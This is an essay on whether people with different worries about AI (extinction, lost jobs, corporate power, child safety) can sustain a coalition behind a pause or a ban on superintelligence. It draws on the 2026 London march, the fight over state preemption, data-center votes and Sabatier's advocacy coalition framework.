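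People worried about extinction have had the same misgiving in reverse. In February 2026, PauseAI UK, a campaign group, and Pull the Plug, which focuses on existing harms, led about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organizers called the march a great success and reported equal turnout from both groups. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he considers AI an existential risk, heard a generic left-wing case against big technology companies. In a comment quoted by Understanding AI, he wrote that this was "not something I want to lend weight to". PauseAI UK had tried to prevent such confusion by keeping its own name, sign-up page and demands. This lets people march together without appearing to endorse each other's arguments, although news coverage may still blur the difference.

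Members can also mislead one another without meaning to. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) introduced the idea of a conflationary alliance, which people form by using one word in different senses. Critch interviewed people about consciousness and concluded that they used the word for whichever inner experiences they valued. They could all agree that consciousness matters morally without knowing how much their meanings differed.

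Members of an incompletely theorized agreement can know that their reasons differ and still agree on the result, whereas members of a conflationary alliance only think they agree on the result, because they use the same word to mean different things. "Superintelligence" and "safe" could both work this way. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, seems to have used "superintelligence" for addictive chatbots and advertising. Organizers can address this problem by defining their terms and telling each group what the others mean by them. If supporters stay after hearing the definitions, their alliance did not depend on confusion about the word. Some members may leave, but they would be people who had never wanted the policy.

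Some supporters are wrong about the facts. According to Understanding AI, press accounts most often cite water use as the reason for local opposition to data centers. At a hearing in Howell Township, Michigan, almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned it. Data centers do use a lot of electricity, but they use little water compared with factories or agriculture. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. An AI safety advocate who wants that ban to pass would obviously be tempted to leave the water claim uncorrected.

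Sunstein would not have told the advocate to keep quiet out of respect. He made exceptions for demonstrable errors, for commitments that reject the basic dignity of all human beings, and for cases where people must argue about fundamentals to resolve a genuine problem. The usual claim about water is a demonstrable error. Still, a national comparison does not show whether a particular town can spare the water, and residents may have other good reasons to object. An advocate can accept their support on those grounds. Repeating the exaggerated claim to win more support would violate the premise that nobody is deceiving anybody, and staying silent while colleagues repeat it comes close to doing so.

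### Whether supporters must understand the danger

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK described the plans for the London march, and one commenter raised a different objection. The commenter argued that the policies that would substantially reduce the danger are radical, such as negotiating an international pause with China or forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips used to train AI. The commenter thought these were politically realistic only if the people involved understood the situation almost accurately, including that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and that nobody knows how to control it reliably. In the commenter's view, talking about present harms would mostly distract them from this. The commenter would have felt differently if campaigners already had an effective, feasible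 policy and needed only a larger coalition to pass it.

This objection has some historical support. Futerman pointed out that fairly small coalitions held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade. Another commenter, Keller Scholl, replied that governments had not considered such technologies a core national interest, whereas the United States and China see AI as one. A government will want to know exactly why it should give up something it values that much.

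But not every supporter has to know. Voters can back a climate treaty without being able to explain the greenhouse effect, as long as the negotiators can. In the missile-defense case that Stix and Maas described, a community of experts worked out the dynamics of nuclear deterrence and persuaded officials without having to teach the public first. A movement that admitted only the well informed might also be too small to matter. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence with carefully hedged demands can rally only so many people.

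This division of labor works if experts write the policy and the public mainly has to want it, but it works less well if the policy burdens the public heavily. The translator's fear for her income may be reason enough to support a two-year limit on large training runs, which would not burden her. It is a much weaker reason to let the government restrict which computer chips she and her neighbors may own. Supporters of that rule would need to believe something close to what the computer scientist believes.

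## Whether the agreement lasts when the reasons call for different actions

Stix and Maas warned that an incompletely theorized agreement could be brittle. People who haven't discussed why they want a policy usually haven't discussed when they would stop wanting it either, so nobody knows which later question will divide them. The faster AI changes, the sooner that question is likely to come up. Stix and Maas therefore saw these agreements as a stopgap and thought the deeper debate would still be necessary.

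A coalition can succeed even if it later breaks up. If the computer scientist and the translator want a two-year halt to training, they have to agree long enough to pass the law and defend it for two years. A modus vivendi, a truce that holds only while it suits both sides, may be enough for that. An open-ended ban is harder to sustain because their agreement has to survive changes in the facts that gave each of them a reason to support it.

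### Four decisions

Anyone who drafts a pause has to decide what stops, how to deal with China, what to exempt and when the pause ends. The table shows what a supporter with only one concern would probably want, though most supporters have several.

| Decision | Extinction | Lost jobs | Corporate power | Child safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of more capable models | Deployment of AI that replaces workers | Data-center building by the largest companies | Release of companion chatbots to minors |
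| China | A treaty with inspections | Protection from Chinese AI that would take the same jobs | No weakening of rules for the sake of a race | The same rules for Chinese and American apps |
| What is exempt | Narrow systems and safety research | Tools that assist workers | Public research and small developers | Anything children do not use |
| When it ends | When humans can reliably control the systems | When displaced workers have new work or income | When companies answer to the public | When products pass tests for use by minors |

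A halt to training would leave every existing model on sale. The translator would keep losing clients to these models, and teenagers could keep talking to the same chatbots. A ban on deployment would help the translator and the teenagers, but companies could still train more dangerous models in private. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht warned that keeping advanced models inside the labs can look like a win for safety but be counterproductive.

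A ban on building data centers would make it harder for companies to train and run models, which may be why it appeals to so many groups. But companies can build elsewhere. Understanding AI reported that after a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. OpenAI has announced a large data center in the United Arab Emirates.

People who march together can still disagree about which uses of AI to exempt. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that at the London march of February 2026, a musician named Andy suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Phil Hazelden, the programmer who marched because of extinction risk, thinks AI will be good for humanity overall if it doesn't kill everyone. Depending on what counted as legitimate, Andy's scheme could forbid much of what Hazelden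 would want to keep.

### When the pause ends

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban: broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. If developers prove that they can control superintelligence, the computer scientist has what he asked for, and he may think that each further month of delay lets people die whom superintelligence could save. The translator still has her complaint, because a superintelligence that reliably does what its owners want would replace her at least as thoroughly as one that doesn't.

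Public buy-in protects her only if enough other people share her objection. If most of the public expects to gain from superintelligence, the ban will end despite her objection. If most people fear for their livelihoods, the ban will continue, and the computer scientist will be campaigning against his former allies. He could avoid this by offering them something in return for their consent, such as a guaranteed income for displaced workers. That would be a new bargain, because the statement sets no condition about jobs.

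People who never want superintelligence can also support a ban that is conditional on safety and public consent, hoping the public will never consent. A supporter who took the conditions at face value might reasonably feel misled if those allies refused to consider any evidence of safety.

### A test from OpenAI

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first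 threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Supporters of a pause would respond in different ways. Some who fear extinction could accept the basic idea, since Stuart Russell described the 2025 statement as merely a requirement for adequate safety measures, though they would presumably insist on an inspector from outside the industry. Others would refuse. Andrea Miotti (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI had already argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence immediately rather than wait for another warning shot. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there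 are no limits.

The translator would gain almost nothing, because AI can take her work without being smarter than people in general. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Someone worried about corporate power would object to companies negotiating their own limits, even though Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should go. A parent would learn nothing from a perplexity score about whether a chatbot is safe for a child.

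If OpenAI added a low first limit, independent inspectors and real penalties, it would meet most of the computer scientist's demands and none of the translator's. The computer scientist would then have to choose between accepting a deal he considers adequate and standing by an ally who gets nothing from it. Opponents of a pause could therefore split the coalition by satisfying one part of it.

### Agreement to block a law

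Coalitions with mixed motives have done best when they only had to oppose something. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Opponents of that provision ranged from Senator Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Woolf described their different motives in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a law that her state had just passed to protect children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the provision violated states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors wrote in a letter that they wanted to keep the power to protect their citizens, but also that they supported "American AI dominance".

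Senator Ted Cruz, who backed the provision, negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened it to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn then joined Senator Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone had realized the provision didn't have enough votes, so some senators who supported it may have voted to remove it because it was going to lose anyway.

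The coalition held because each member only had to prefer the existing law to the proposal. The existing law also left every state free to pass its own rules, so Paxton could have child protection and light regulation of everything else without persuading Sanders to want the same. A national pause would not leave states that freedom.

Local votes on data centers have worked in a similar way. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in the November 2026 elections, with populists on the left and right on the same side. Someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about superintelligence could cast the same vote.

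### Agreement on what to do instead

The Future of Life Institute brought many of the same people together in Washington on September 15, 2026, for its Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted executive action. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's policy proposals as far apart.

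A president could combine the proposals by threatening to withhold chips unless China signs a treaty. But a president who had already cut China off would have less to offer Xi in return for signing. Sanders and Bannon disagree about whether China is a country that must be persuaded to stop or a rival to be held back, and agreeing on the dangers of AI will not settle that.

Other speakers had different remedies. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, interviewed two of them before the event. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on how schools use AI, which protects students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. The speakers didn't have to settle these differences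 to appear together, and the event may still have helped. Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

The London march had a similarly modest demand. PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. The group counted more than 300 people, while Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including those who attended a discussion afterward. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK considered the march a success.

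Hazelden was less satisfied. He thought it important for groups with deep disagreements to work together on shared interests, but did not feel that the other side was cooperating with him. In the discussion afterward, he heard people at one table report that they could all agree on letting users hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. That is a much smaller demand than a pause, though people who had just met could not reasonably be expected to draft a pause proposal.

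### A bill that postpones the disagreement

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a data-center ban that would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI suggested that this approach could unite many groups. Local campaigners would get an immediate reprieve, while unions, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates would gain leverage over the legislation.

The bill has a definite end point, but it doesn't specify what comprehensive legislation would contain. If Congress passed a law that protected children and ignored superintelligence, construction could resume and the AI safety advocates would lose their leverage. Each group therefore has an incentive to get its own demands into that law first. Unions may not know what to ask for. The journalist Brian Merchant doubted that the head of the largest US union federation could say clearly what it wants from AI policy.

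The camps around the bill have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. In California, the state senator Scott Wiener, known for an AI safety bill, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener won the seat in November.

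By then the two camps had separate funding networks. Gage described one that wants binding rules for frontier labs and received $40 million from Anthropic, itself a frontier lab. The other, which includes teachers' unions and AI-industry employees, considers the control of AI a bigger problem than the technology itself. One of its groups, Guardrails Alliance, says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". These networks would have difficulty merging because one depends on the kind of money the other campaigns against. However, the split did no obvious electoral harm in 2026. All ten candidates the second network targeted in the general election lost, although most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

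### Whether other causes take over

Leicht argued in September 2025 that AI safety advocates should not try to build a mass movement, because the policies that would make AI safer change as the technology does. Large movements change their demands slowly, since members often see a change as a betrayal. A movement organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations per training run, would already have been making an unworkable demand.

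They also need visible progress. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expected members to drift toward related causes they found more attractive, such as jobs, the environment and hostility to technology companies, until those causes determined what the movement asked for. He preferred narrow groups that each represent one constituency, such as young people or artists, and can join forces case by case.

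His comparison was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many motives behind one policy but could not transfer their support to another issue. The example also favors the organizers, since the campaign won. But its supporters then had to decide what leaving would involve, and they argued about it for years.

In reply, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. The group thus uses an incompletely theorized agreement as a membership rule. Miller has added that the demand is harder to distort because it is in PauseAI's name. Cathy Rogers, who researches social movements, observed that climate campaigners disagree about much but share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She was unsure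 whether people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal, and suggested that their groups meet regularly to look for one.

Events since then give each side some support. The clearest ballot-box victories have been over local data centers, which is roughly the drift Leicht predicted. But Sanders, who is best known for opposing corporate power, moved in the other direction. He began 2026 with a bill about data center construction, and by September he and Representative Greg Casar had announced another to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, the central demand of people who fear extinction.

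### What lasting coalitions have in common

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how alliances over public policy form and why some last a decade or more. He sorted beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are about matters such as human nature and the relative value of freedom and equality. Policy core beliefs apply to one area of policy, and include how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare matters most. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as which rule would work best in a particular case. Sabatier predicted that members of a lasting coalition would largely share policy core beliefs but disagree more often about details.

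This suggests that the agreement between the computer scientist and the translator may not last. They support the same measure but hold different policy core beliefs about which danger is serious. An agreement between an evangelical and an atheist who both think that nobody should build what humans cannot control is more likely to last, because their disagreement about God belongs to the deep core.

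Simon Matti and Annica Sandström tested the framework in *The Rationale Determining Advocacy Coalitions* (2011), a study of how Sweden manages wolves, bears and other large carnivores. They surveyed people involved in the policy, mapped who coordinated with whom, and compared that network with their beliefs. People with similar policy core beliefs, especially about values and priorities, were more likely to coordinate, but people with similar deep core beliefs were not. People also didn't choose partners mainly for their perceived influence.

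The study supports Sabatier's account of who works together, but a one-time survey cannot show how long they will keep doing so. It also cannot rule out that people come to share beliefs because they work together, which would be encouraging for groups that have only recently started working together. People in a dispute over wolves also have years to sort themselves into camps, whereas many who now want an AI pause had no opinion on the subject in 2022.

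### Making the agreement last longer

Supporters can make the agreement less brittle by settling the four decisions in the text of their demand. A bill that specifies a computing limit, its exemptions and a position on China will attract fewer people than a call to slow down, but its supporters will have fewer disagreements to discover later. Leicht's objection that fixed limits go out of date is a good reason to have such a law expire soon, since a limit may work well enough for two years even if it would be useless in ten.

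Each group could also state publicly what would make it withdraw. The computer scientist might name the evidence of control that would satisfy him, and the translator the protection for displaced workers that would satisfy her. If she could get that protection through a separate law, she would not need to make it a condition for lifting a pause. Such statements are easier to make when groups keep separate names and demands, as the London organizers did, because a group can then leave one campaign without appearing to abandon its cause.

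A time limit has a drawback for people who fear extinction, since companies could wait for the pause to expire and then resume training. Howell Township in Michigan imposed only a six-month moratorium on data centers, and the developer withdrew its project, but a frontier lab is unlikely to give up so easily. Supporters could instead require lawmakers to vote on renewing the pause. Before each vote, supporters would have to explain again why they wanted the pause, which would give them a regular occasion for the debate they had postponed.
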